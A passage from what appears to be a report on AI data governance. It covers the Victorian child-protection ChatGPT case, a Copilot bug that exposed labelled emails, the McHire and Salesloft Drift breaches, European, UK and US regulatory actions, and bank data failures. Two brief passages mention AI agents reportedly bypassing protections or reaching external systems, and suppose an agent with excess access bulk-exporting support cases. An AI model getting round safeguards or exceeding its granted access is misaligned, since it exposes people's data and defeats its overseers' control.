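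Some kinds of exposure are much easier to discover than others, so publicised cases are not a representative sample. Suppose in one year employees paste personal data into chatbots 1,000 times and criminals break into ten AI vendors. If one in 500 pastes and half of the break-ins become public, people will read about two pastes and five break-ins, although pastes were 100 times as common. Individual cases can therefore show how controls fail, but not how often each kind of exposure happens.

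### A child-protection report written with ChatGPT

Around September 2023, a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. Such reports help the court decide whether a child needs protection and where the child should live. This one concerned a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child.

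The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, gives a full account in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*. The worker's report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but elsewhere it listed the doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided.

A team manager approved the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing noticed its odd language and weak risk assessment. The department replaced the report and told the people affected. It reported the incident to OVIC in December 2023. The errors did not change any decision about the child.

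The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the writing look more professional, but denied entering personal information. Nobody could check this directly, because the department's logs showed who had visited the site but not what they had typed. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other details about the child, the parents and a carer. Names appeared throughout the passages that seemed to come from ChatGPT, and removing them and then putting them back would have taken up much of the time saved. Colleagues also indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names when showing the team how to use ChatGPT. The department lost control of the information when it went to OpenAI.

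The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. In 100 of them, or about 13%, it found signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling and unusually flattering descriptions of parents. The count is rough because reviewers sometimes disagreed and found it hard to distinguish ChatGPT's errors from the unit's own poor work. They did not think any of the other documents had distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the court report had.

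Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees visited the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. Many may never have entered anything confidential. In April 2024 the department emailed them all to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

#### The rules and training that existed

The department had a policy on acceptable use of technology, online courses on privacy and security, and a code of conduct. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions for managers that mentioned the risks of generative AI. But it had no specific rule on when staff could use ChatGPT and had not trained ordinary staff to use it safely. It also had not blocked the site, although it could have.

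The department issued guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, about 11 months after ChatGPT's release and probably a few weeks after the worker drafted the report. It told staff not to enter client information and to avoid using the tools for child-protection questions. It also told them to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves, which OVIC thought weakened the message. At least 500 people attended each of two lunchtime sessions on AI, but the sessions dealt mostly with phishing and other outside threats.

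In its defence, the department pointed out that the worker had broken several parts of the acceptable use policy. OVIC thought it unrealistic to expect staff to work out from general rules whether and how they could use such a new tool. OVIC's point is a good reply to the argument that technology-neutral rules are enough. The old policy covered what the worker did, but colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for at least three months and apparently nobody stopped it.

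#### The breaches and the order

OVIC found that the department had breached two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, complete and up to date. Principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse, loss and unauthorised access or disclosure. OVIC judged both breaches serious, and in September 2024 it ordered the department to:

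1. Tell child-protection staff not to use ChatGPT or similar tools for their work.
2. Block 15 named tools on their computers.
3. Search regularly for new tools of the same kind, so that it could block those too.
4. Prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot.
5. Notify OVIC when it had taken each of these steps.
6. Report to OVIC four times, up to September 2026, on how well they were working.

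The order required the department to keep the blocks in place until 5 November 2026, and disobeying it would have been a criminal offence. The department accepted that it had breached both principles but called the case an isolated incident. That description is hard to reconcile with its own review, even if many of the 100 suspected cases were false alarms.

The two breaches need different remedies. If the department had bought a secure version of ChatGPT, with a contract that limited what OpenAI could do with the text, the disclosure might have been lawful, but the report would have been just as misleading. A more accurate model might have described the doll's significance correctly, but the family's details would still have gone to an outside company. The department acknowledged that even a secure, approved tool can harm the quality of data if nobody checks the output properly.

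OVIC allowed that better models or controls might eventually justify lifting the blocks. It has since drawn on the case in guidance for the whole Victorian public sector. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) treats personal information that an AI tool generates as newly collected, so an agency has duties over the tool's output as well as what staff put in.

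### Confidential emails in Microsoft Copilot

Blocking outside tools does not help when an approved assistant uses data it is not supposed to use. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can use an employee's emails to answer questions, and an organisation can set a policy to stop it from using emails labelled confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes a fault, first identified on 21 January 2026, that led Copilot to summarise labelled emails in users' Sent and Draft folders despite such policies.

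Microsoft's software failed to apply the labels and policies that were in place. In a statement to the BBC, quoted by the web portal GMX, Microsoft said its access controls had "remained intact" and the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It also said it had updated the configuration for business customers worldwide.

If so, this was much milder than a leak to strangers, because the users had written the emails themselves. But the fault could still have led to a leak. For example, a manager at the electricity company might draft a confidential email about an employee's illness, then ask Copilot for a summary of the week to send to the team. If the summary mentioned the illness, the manager might not notice before sending it.

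Microsoft was responsible for this fault, and only Microsoft could correct it. But Copilot can also reveal confidential files when it works as designed. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, and that security experts worry about how much that is. For example, someone in personnel may have saved a list of planned redundancies in a folder that the whole company can open. Hardly anyone would have found it by browsing, but an employee who asks Copilot about the future of their department could now get an answer based on it. In this case the personnel department made the mistake, perhaps years before the company bought Copilot.

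Microsoft is working on a partial remedy. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that a planned setting would keep sensitive material out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork tool even if nobody had labelled it. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. The setting will work only if the organisation's software has already recognised the material as sensitive, so it will probably miss some files. Correcting the permissions on the folder would be more reliable.

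### The McDonald's hiring chatbot

Many McDonald's franchisees screen job applicants through McHire, a website where applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot supplied by the vendor Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system by guessing an old test account's password, which was "123456" according to Krebs on Security (2025). They could then open applicants' chats because the system did not properly check which records the account was entitled to see.

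News reports put the number of exposed records at 64 million, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. Communications of the ACM adds that some reports also mentioned home addresses and personality tests. But according to Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025), the researchers opened only seven chat records, five of which contained an applicant's details, and most records in the system contained no personal information. Both accounts can be right, since 64 million is the number of records that could be accessed, while the researchers saw the details of only five applicants. Paradox.ai also said that nobody else had logged in to the account since 2019.

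Paradox.ai had controls that should have caught the problem. It strengthened its password rules after creating the account but never changed this password, and its annual security tests missed both faults. In February 2019 it announced that it had passed audits against two demanding security standards. It later told Krebs on Security that its contractors did not have to meet the same standards as its own staff at the time. Ontario's officials approved AI vendors without seeing such certificates. Asking for them is sensible, but Paradox.ai passed its audits and still left a test account open for about six years.

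SC Media reports that McDonald's blamed its vendor, Paradox.ai, which accepted responsibility. Blaming the vendor for the password is fair, but the applicants had approached McDonald's, and most had probably never heard of Paradox.ai. McDonald's told Paradox.ai to fix the system immediately, and it did so the same day, so McDonald's, at least, had considerable influence over its vendor once it knew about the problem.

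Paradox.ai disabled the account, corrected the second fault, published an address for reporting security problems, and announced that it would pay researchers who found more of them. It described the incident as limited to one customer. Krebs on Security doubted that other customers were much safer, because malicious software on a Paradox.ai developer's device had stolen hundreds of passwords, many weak or reused. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger form of login since 2020. The stolen passwords are evidence of poor security habits, but not that any more applicants' data was exposed.

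### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept customer records. The connection relied on a token, a credential that lets one program use another without a person logging in each time. Anyone who stole the token could read whatever Drift was allowed to read.

Salesloft, which owned Drift, traced the breach to its account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. The Record reports that hackers had access to the account from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens, according to the company's statement in CyberScoop. When Salesloft published these findings in September, it had not explained how the hackers got into the GitHub account.

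In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thieves used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and access keys that would let them into other systems. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

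#### One customer that lost data

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed account of the theft of its data (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days exploring it. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases and customers' contact details in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August and had notified all the affected customers by 2 September.

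Customers can write anything in a support case, as they can in the electricity company's complaints. Some Cloudflare customers had pasted in passwords or access keys while seeking help, although Cloudflare did not ask for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign of misuse. A sensitivity classification based on what a form asks for would have missed these credentials. Deleting old support cases would have left fewer credentials for a thief to find.

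Cloudflare accepted responsibility even though Salesloft had lost the tokens, writing, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use." It removed Salesloft's software, disconnected all outside services from Salesforce, and reconnected them with stricter controls and new credentials, which it began replacing every week.

#### One customer that didn't

The thieves also tried to use a stolen token to get into the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells login and security products. They failed because Okta had set the account to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach.

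Okta has a commercial interest in telling this story, but the comparison is better evidence than most advice after a breach because both companies used Drift, faced the same theft and relied on the same Salesforce service. Okta had also installed the control before the theft, not chosen it with hindsight. Later that year, thieves stole tokens from another vendor, Gainsight, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the company's data was again safe.

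CyberScoop explains that many companies do without the control because they have to set it up by hand, often with help from every vendor involved. Okta adds that many online services don't offer it, though Salesforce does.

SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce restored its connection to Salesloft's products on 7 September 2025. In March 2026, Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). Salesloft described this as a move to more advanced technology and didn't mention the breach, so it is unclear how much the breach contributed to the decision.

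### Agents with too much access

An agent could cause a similar loss even if no one stole the data. None of the incidents above involved an agent acting on its own, so this claim has to rest on how agents work.

The Copilot fault shows that software can sometimes skip a restriction, but an agent with very wide permissions could expose data without skipping one. An agent with the access that Drift had at Cloudflare could copy every support case as quickly as the thief did if it misunderstood an instruction to send a colleague "the case file".

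Narrowing access and requiring a person to approve any large export would help against both the thief and the agent. These measures would do much less to prevent small mistakes, such as the electricity company's refund agent emailing one customer's medical details to another. Preventing that requires checking the content and recipient before the email is sent.

### What would have prevented each exposure

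The table asks whether a new policy, a clear owner or an ordinary existing control would have prevented each documented case.

| Case | New policy | Clear owner | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian court report | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably, by blocking the site |
| McDonald's chatbot | No, a stronger password rule already existed | Probably | Yes, by closing the unused account |
| Drift | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes, by restricting network addresses |
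| Copilot emails | No, the policies were already in place | No | Not by customers, though Microsoft could have tested the restriction better |

In Victoria, a clear ban on ChatGPT might have deterred the worker, who had demonstrated it openly to colleagues. But the worker was already ignoring other rules, and OVIC concluded that guidance alone could not manage the risk in child protection. If someone had been clearly responsible for staff use of AI, they might have acted on the warnings that managers heard in May 2023. Blocking ChatGPT would have been more reliable, at least on the department's own computers.

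The department knew something about the risk and could have blocked the site, which fits the view that organisations postpone their duties. The example is fairly mild, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and the department was only weeks from issuing guidance.

Paradox.ai's old account fits that view less well. Nobody seems to have decided to leave the account open, and closing it would have taken almost no effort. The company probably forgot about it, which is more likely when an account has no named owner. An annual list of accounts unused for a year would have included it in 2020.

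For Drift's customers, restricting network addresses took work, and a company that put it off would have saved money every year until the breach in August 2025. Someone responsible for the connection might have asked why a sales chatbot needed to read support cases, but only if that person also understood Salesforce's permissions. Salesloft also failed in ways that its customers could not have corrected.

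The organisations that used Copilot had already taken the precautions that the other cases suggest. They had a policy, had labelled the emails, and had chosen an approved tool. The most they could still have done was test the tool, for instance by putting a harmless sentence in a draft email, labelling the email confidential, and asking Copilot about it every week. Testing would not have prevented the fault, but it could have revealed it within days.

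## What regulators and courts have done about AI data

Regulators can impose very large fines on organisations that misuse personal data. With AI, they have so far achieved more by questioning developers and ordering them to stop. A court overturned the best-known fine over a chatbot.

### How large a fine can be

The GDPR's highest limit on fines applies to breaches such as using personal data without a legal basis or refusing people their rights over their data. For these, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. The limit is therefore €20 million for a company with a turnover of €300 million, and €80 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. The UK's version of the GDPR works the same way, with £17.5 million in place of €20 million.

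A lower maximum fine applies to missing impact assessments, inadequate contracts with processors and late notices of data breaches. The AI Act sets its own maximum fine for violations of Article 10, its rule on training and test data, but regulators can't impose fines under it until Article 10 applies, in December 2027 at the earliest.

| Breach | Limit, whichever is greater | Turnover of €300 million | Turnover of €2 billion |
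|---|---|---|---|
| No legal basis for using personal data (GDPR) | €20 million or 4% | €20 million | €80 million |
| No impact assessment (GDPR) | €10 million or 2% | €10 million | €40 million |
| Poor data governance in a high-risk system (AI Act) | €15 million or 3% | €15 million | €60 million |

The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two figures. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 for breaching Article 10, but in theory up to €20 million under the GDPR.

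Most companies' legal exposure is far greater than any fine they are likely to pay, because a fine has to be proportionate. The regulator considers how serious the breach was, whether the company was negligent and how well it cooperated. Regulators can also order a company to stop using data, which may cost the company more than a fine if its main product is a model.

### When a model still contains personal data

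The GDPR does not mention AI models, so regulators had to work out how it applies to a model trained on personal data. Ireland's regulator asked for a common position from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national regulators sit. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model is anonymous, when a company may train one without people's consent, and what happens if the training was unlawful.

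A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and they decide case by case from the developer's documentation.

By this test, the small Llama model that memorised most of the contact details that appeared ten times in its training data is clearly not anonymous. Models trained with differential privacy have a better claim to being anonymous, because Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from them in 9,600 attempts. But that result only shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3 in 9,600, or 0.03%. A service receiving a million similar prompts a day could still reveal about 300 details a day. The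 EDPB does not say what rate would be insignificant.

Developers who don't have people's consent often rely on legitimate interest. Before weighing that interest against people's rights, regulators check that it is lawful, clearly stated and real, and that the company couldn't pursue it in a less intrusive way.

Suppose the electricity company wants to fine-tune a model on old complaints so that it drafts better replies. That aim is legitimate, but the company would struggle to show that it needs customers' real names and account numbers, because the model would learn just as much about style from letters with invented ones. The company also has to consider what customers could reasonably expect. A customer who mentioned an illness to explain a late payment probably did not expect her letter to be used to train a model. Legitimate interest would also not be enough to use her health data,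 which needs a separate exception under the GDPR.

If the balancing test goes against a company, it can add safeguards to try to change the result. The EDPB suggests leaving some time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. A developer that collects text from the web could skip sites whose owners object to this use. Safeguards that the GDPR already requires do not count.

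#### Models that developers trained unlawfully

If a developer had no legal basis for training, a regulator can fine it or order it to delete the data it used unlawfully. If the developer can't delete only that data, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate. The regulator can consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

Other companies may already be using the model by then. If the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects each of them to have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. The electricity company should ask its vendor about both before it buys the assistant, and ask more questions if the assistant will handle sensitive matters. A developer's declaration that it complies with data protection law is useful evidence but not conclusive.

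If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. A developer could therefore train on data it had no right to use, remove everything that identifies people, and keep a model whose abilities come partly from that data. A regulator could still punish the training itself, but a developer that expected no punishment would expect to lose little by breaking the law. However, the GDPR exists to protect personal data, and a truly anonymous model does not reveal any.

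### Ireland's supervision before launch

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, leads their supervision across the EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews how one of its units supervised AI from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily show the regulator their plans before a product reaches the European market, in a process separate from formal inquiries.

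In those five years, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026), the unit dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The yearly number rose sharply with generative AI. The regulator read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents, and most of its reviews ended in recommendations. It reports significant improvements in the legal basis for using data, the information given to people, the amount of data used, and the protection of children.

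Most reviews ended in recommendations, so the regulator usually thought that even companies with large legal departments could improve their plans. But some recommendations may have been minor, and the review is the regulator's account of its own work. It also provides little information about companies that never asked for advice.

Meta's case shows how much regulators can change a company's plans before AI training begins. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) reports that Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details and filter the model's output. The paper describes the new conditions as bearing little resemblance to the original plan.

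In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September.

Both interventions had a practical advantage over a later fine, because if a regulator keeps a post out of a training set, nobody has to remove it from the model's weights. Meta also lost almost a year, which may have worried its managers more than a fine would have.

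### The UK's agreements with ten developers

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, explains that the ICO had selected 11 companies by their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. The ICO paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into Grok. That investigation was still under way in October.

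The main fault was an old one. In December 2024 Almond (2024), in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, wrote for the ICO that it had found a serious lack of transparency in the industry, especially about training data. The ICO now asks developers to do four things, which Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, lists:

- identify a lawful basis for training on personal data;
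- give people meaningful information about it;
- let people exercise their rights;
- show that their safeguards materially reduce the risk.

None of these demands is new. In 2018, a company that used personal data for any purpose already needed a lawful basis and had to tell people what it was doing.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples of the changes. Anthropic's updated privacy policy for non-users now explains the separate purposes for which the company uses their data at different stages of developing a model. Apple has said it will update its privacy documents and legitimate interest assessment to explain why it uses training data, which safety measures it applies, and how it filters some data out.

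Both examples concern documents. A clearer policy helps people find out that a developer may hold their data, but does not by itself keep that data out of a model. Other commitments, such as stronger ways to exercise rights and tougher checks on safeguards, would probably make more difference. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. Until it reports the results, the promises are better evidence of earlier gaps than of improvement.

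The ICO had earlier secured changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, according to its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026). Some of these changes stopped the use of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations.

The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices make compliance technically difficult, and it has raised the matter with the government. This supports the view that existing rules do not fit models well, at least for data already in the weights. The technical difficulty doesn't explain why developers needed about two years of scrutiny to explain their practices better.

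The ICO is turning to AI agents next. It has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses in which agents reportedly bypassed protections or reached external systems. It also collected evidence on agents until 20 November 2026 and will use it to write guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted faster than any other in Europe. In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT and ten days after a data breach, it temporarily banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. It conditionally suspended the ban in April. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced age checks.

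The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It accused the company of failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before training its models, telling people too little, and having no system to check users' ages. It also accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach to the regulator and of not running a campaign the regulator had ordered earlier.

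On 18 March 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI because the wrong regulator had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). If a company's only EU base is in one country, that country's regulator normally leads cross-border cases about its data use. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so each national regulator could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante formally opened its case, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base.

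The Garante sent Ireland its files on breaches that were still continuing and kept its files on those it considered finished by that date. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the old one has already made a final decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a judge would have to examine the breaches in detail just to decide which regulator had the power to examine them.

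The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, including several to the findings themselves. The judgment therefore does not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. The day after the ruling, before the court had published its reasons, the Garante said it could not yet assess whether to appeal.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the timing of such corporate steps can decide whether a fine stands. That is true of this case, but the rule has the good purpose of preventing two regulators from claiming the same case or every regulator from leaving it to another. Several other regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland. It is more worrying that, by March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

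In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon over targeted advertising. The court agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but ruled that the regulator should have assessed whether the company was at fault. The case was not about AI, but it shows again that a court can uphold a regulator's finding of a breach and still annul the fine.

Italy's other well-known ban, which barred the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from the Italian market for failing to engage with the GDPR's requirements, was still in force in March 2026. Seven months later, DeepSeek was among the ten developers with commitments in the UK. Its attitude to regulators may have changed, or it may have found the British terms easier to accept.

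### Clearview AI, an older case

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet, without asking the people in them, and built a search tool for police and other agencies. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it between €20 million and €30.5 million. France fined it a further €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had obeyed its original order.

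The British case went much like OpenAI's. The ICO fined Clearview just over £7.5 million in May 2022 and told it to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the decision, mainly because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose work it thought data protection law did not cover. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues.

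Clearview could ignore its fines because it is an American company with no office in the EU, so European regulators have little they can seize or close. A British electricity company couldn't do the same. The case mainly shows that a regulator can announce a large penalty without changing a company's behaviour.

### American orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In several cases it has required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them.

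In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It also had to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

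Like the electricity company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid bought its AI from outside vendors. It used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted customers whom the software had wrongly matched. The FTC held Rite Aid responsible for failing to test the software and train its staff, even though it hadn't built the software. Under a settlement in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any models it had built from them.

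Deleting the model avoids having to remove one person's data from it, which nobody can do reliably. It also takes away what the company gained from the breach, which a fine may not do. But these companies all agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such orders on a company that objected.

The effect of such an order depends heavily on the model. The electricity company could fine-tune a new one without the unlawful records fairly cheaply, so it would lose little. A large developer might lose a product that millions of people use, so a regulator that has to be proportionate would probably order something milder. Deletion therefore most threatens a small company with one valuable model. None of these three cases involved a large language model.

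### Developers and ordinary organisations

The table lists the main cases alongside two involving ordinary organisations. In one, an order made a government department in Victoria block ChatGPT for its child-protection staff. In the other, the leisure centre operator Serco Leisure used biometric technology without adequate legal grounds, according to GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*.

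| Organisation | Role | Main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in Italy | Developer | Legal basis and information | Court annulled the fine in 2026 without examining the breaches |
| Meta, in Ireland | Developer | Training on public posts | Paused in 2024, resumed in 2025 with safeguards |
| X, in Ireland | Developer's partner | Training on public posts | Agreed to stop in 2024 |
| Clearview AI, in the UK | Developer | Legal basis | Back before the lower tribunal since 2025 |
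| Serco Leisure, in the UK | Employer | Face and fingerprint scans to record attendance | Ordered to stop in 2024 |
| Rite Aid, in the US | Retailer | Untested facial recognition | Ban and deletion in a 2023 settlement |
| Victorian department | Public body | Accuracy and security | Ordered to block AI tools in 2024 |

Regulators direct most of their active supervision at developers. The Irish unit deals with multinational technology companies, and the ICO's programme covered only developers. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) lists the ICO's three priorities as the development of large general-purpose models, automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and facial recognition by the police. Some ordinary employers and public bodies fall within these priorities, but the electricity company's customer service assistant does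 not. The ICO would probably look at it only after a complaint or a reported breach, and customers are unlikely to complain about a search index they have never heard of.

This is a reasonable use of a small staff. The ICO estimates that 18 million people in the UK use AI, and a change to one popular product can affect a large share of them. But it leaves much of the governance gap unaddressed. Even if every developer wrote a perfect privacy notice, the electricity company's marketing staff could still read complaints through a badly configured index.

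The list may also undercount cases involving ordinary organisations. If an AI assistant leaked customers' records, a regulator might treat the leak as a routine security breach, and people counting AI cases would miss it.

Developers keep falling short on the same duties: having a clear legal basis, giving people enough information, and offering them good ways to object. These duties are older than ChatGPT, and writing down a legal basis before training requires no new technology. This fairly strongly supports the view that organisations neglect duties they know about. The support is weaker for the legal basis, because regulators had no common position on legitimate interest for training until December 2024, and weakest for removing data from finished models, where even the ICO accepts that the technical difficulties are real.

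The cases also help to explain why waiting can save a company money. Suppose the electricity company has a turnover of €2 billion and could prevent a serious breach for €60,000 a year. If its managers expect the maximum fine of €80 million, prevention is worthwhile once the yearly chance of a fine exceeds 0.075%. If they expect a fine of €1 million, the chance has to exceed 6%. The actual chance is probably much lower than 6% for a company that regulators examine only after complaints.

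## How earlier failures of data governance compare

The world's biggest banks, the credit bureau Equifax, Facebook and a London hospital trust all had serious failures of data governance before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If those failures had much the same causes as the AI cases, most of the governance gap is an old problem, and the time it took to repair them gives a rough idea of how long the gap could last.

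### Banks that could not add up their risks

In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not reliably work out how much they could lose if a large company collapsed. The company might owe money to a bank's branches in London, New York and Singapore, each with its own records and perhaps its own spelling of the company's name.

In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles for collecting and reporting data on risk, usually known as BCBS 239. Eleven of them apply to banks and cover matters such as governance, IT systems, accuracy and speed. The committee expected the largest banks to comply by 1 January 2016 (Lovegrove, 2015, *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation*).

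Hardly any banks met the deadline for complying with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation. A progress report after the deadline found one fully compliant bank, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. The April 2020 report found none. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) assessed 31 banks on data from June 2022 and found two that were fully compliant.

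The figure of two banks out of 31 makes compliance look worse than it was, because a bank had to meet all 11 principles fully to be counted. If each bank had a 78% chance of fully meeting each principle, independently of the others, about 6.5% of banks, or two in 31, would meet all 11. The real chance of meeting each principle was probably lower, since banks that do badly on one principle tend to do badly on others. But most banks were at least largely compliant, meaning that they needed only minor improvements.

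More worryingly, the average ratings for governance, timeliness of data and accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022. One bank dropped to the lowest possible rating for governance. The committee acknowledges that tougher inspections may explain part of the decline.

The review supports more than one explanation of the delay. Banks' programmes were often underfunded and got too little attention from boards and senior managers, which fits the view that organisations postpone their duties. But banks also had old, fragmented computer systems that were hard to replace, and their businesses kept changing during the work. The law is a weaker explanation because banks had three years' notice, although some countries never made the principles binding.

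Supervisors mostly responded to delays by sending follow-up letters or telling banks to arrange independent reviews. They seldom required a bank to hold more capital or restricted its payments to shareholders, even after years of slow progress.

The banks also tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years while running long programmes to repair their data. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly, so they may have been sincere. Companies that answer surveys about AI governance could easily overrate themselves in the same way.

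The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that some banks still have fragmented responsibilities and inattentive senior managers. Banks also still struggle with data lineage (tracing data from its origin to its final use). The newsletter gives no new count of compliant banks. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, calls the newsletter little more than a friendly reminder.

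Banks hope AI will help them trace their data, but the committee says this use is at an early stage and depends on good data. A bank that puts off repairing its data until AI can do it may have to make the repairs before the AI will work.

One bank in the 2023 review did make progress. It named owners for data at every stage of the data's route through the bank, and a committee chaired by the chief executive checked progress every month. Anyone unsure what a figure meant could ask its owner. Supervisors picked this example and did not name the bank, so it is hard to say how much of the progress was due to the owners alone.

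### Citigroup's six years of repairs

In 2020 Citigroup, one of the banks covered by the 2016 deadline, mistakenly sent about $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon. Almazora (2026), in *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B*, writes that the error prompted regulators to demand better risk management and data governance. But the underlying problems predated the error, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described them as a "long-standing failure" when it announced a penalty that October (OCC, 2020).

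The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million. It found that the bank lacked clearly defined roles, had been unable to develop and carry out a full plan for its data problems, and told its board too little about them. It also found that the bank's pay failed to reward good risk management. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. A separate order required it to fix the problems and to check with the OCC before any significant acquisition.

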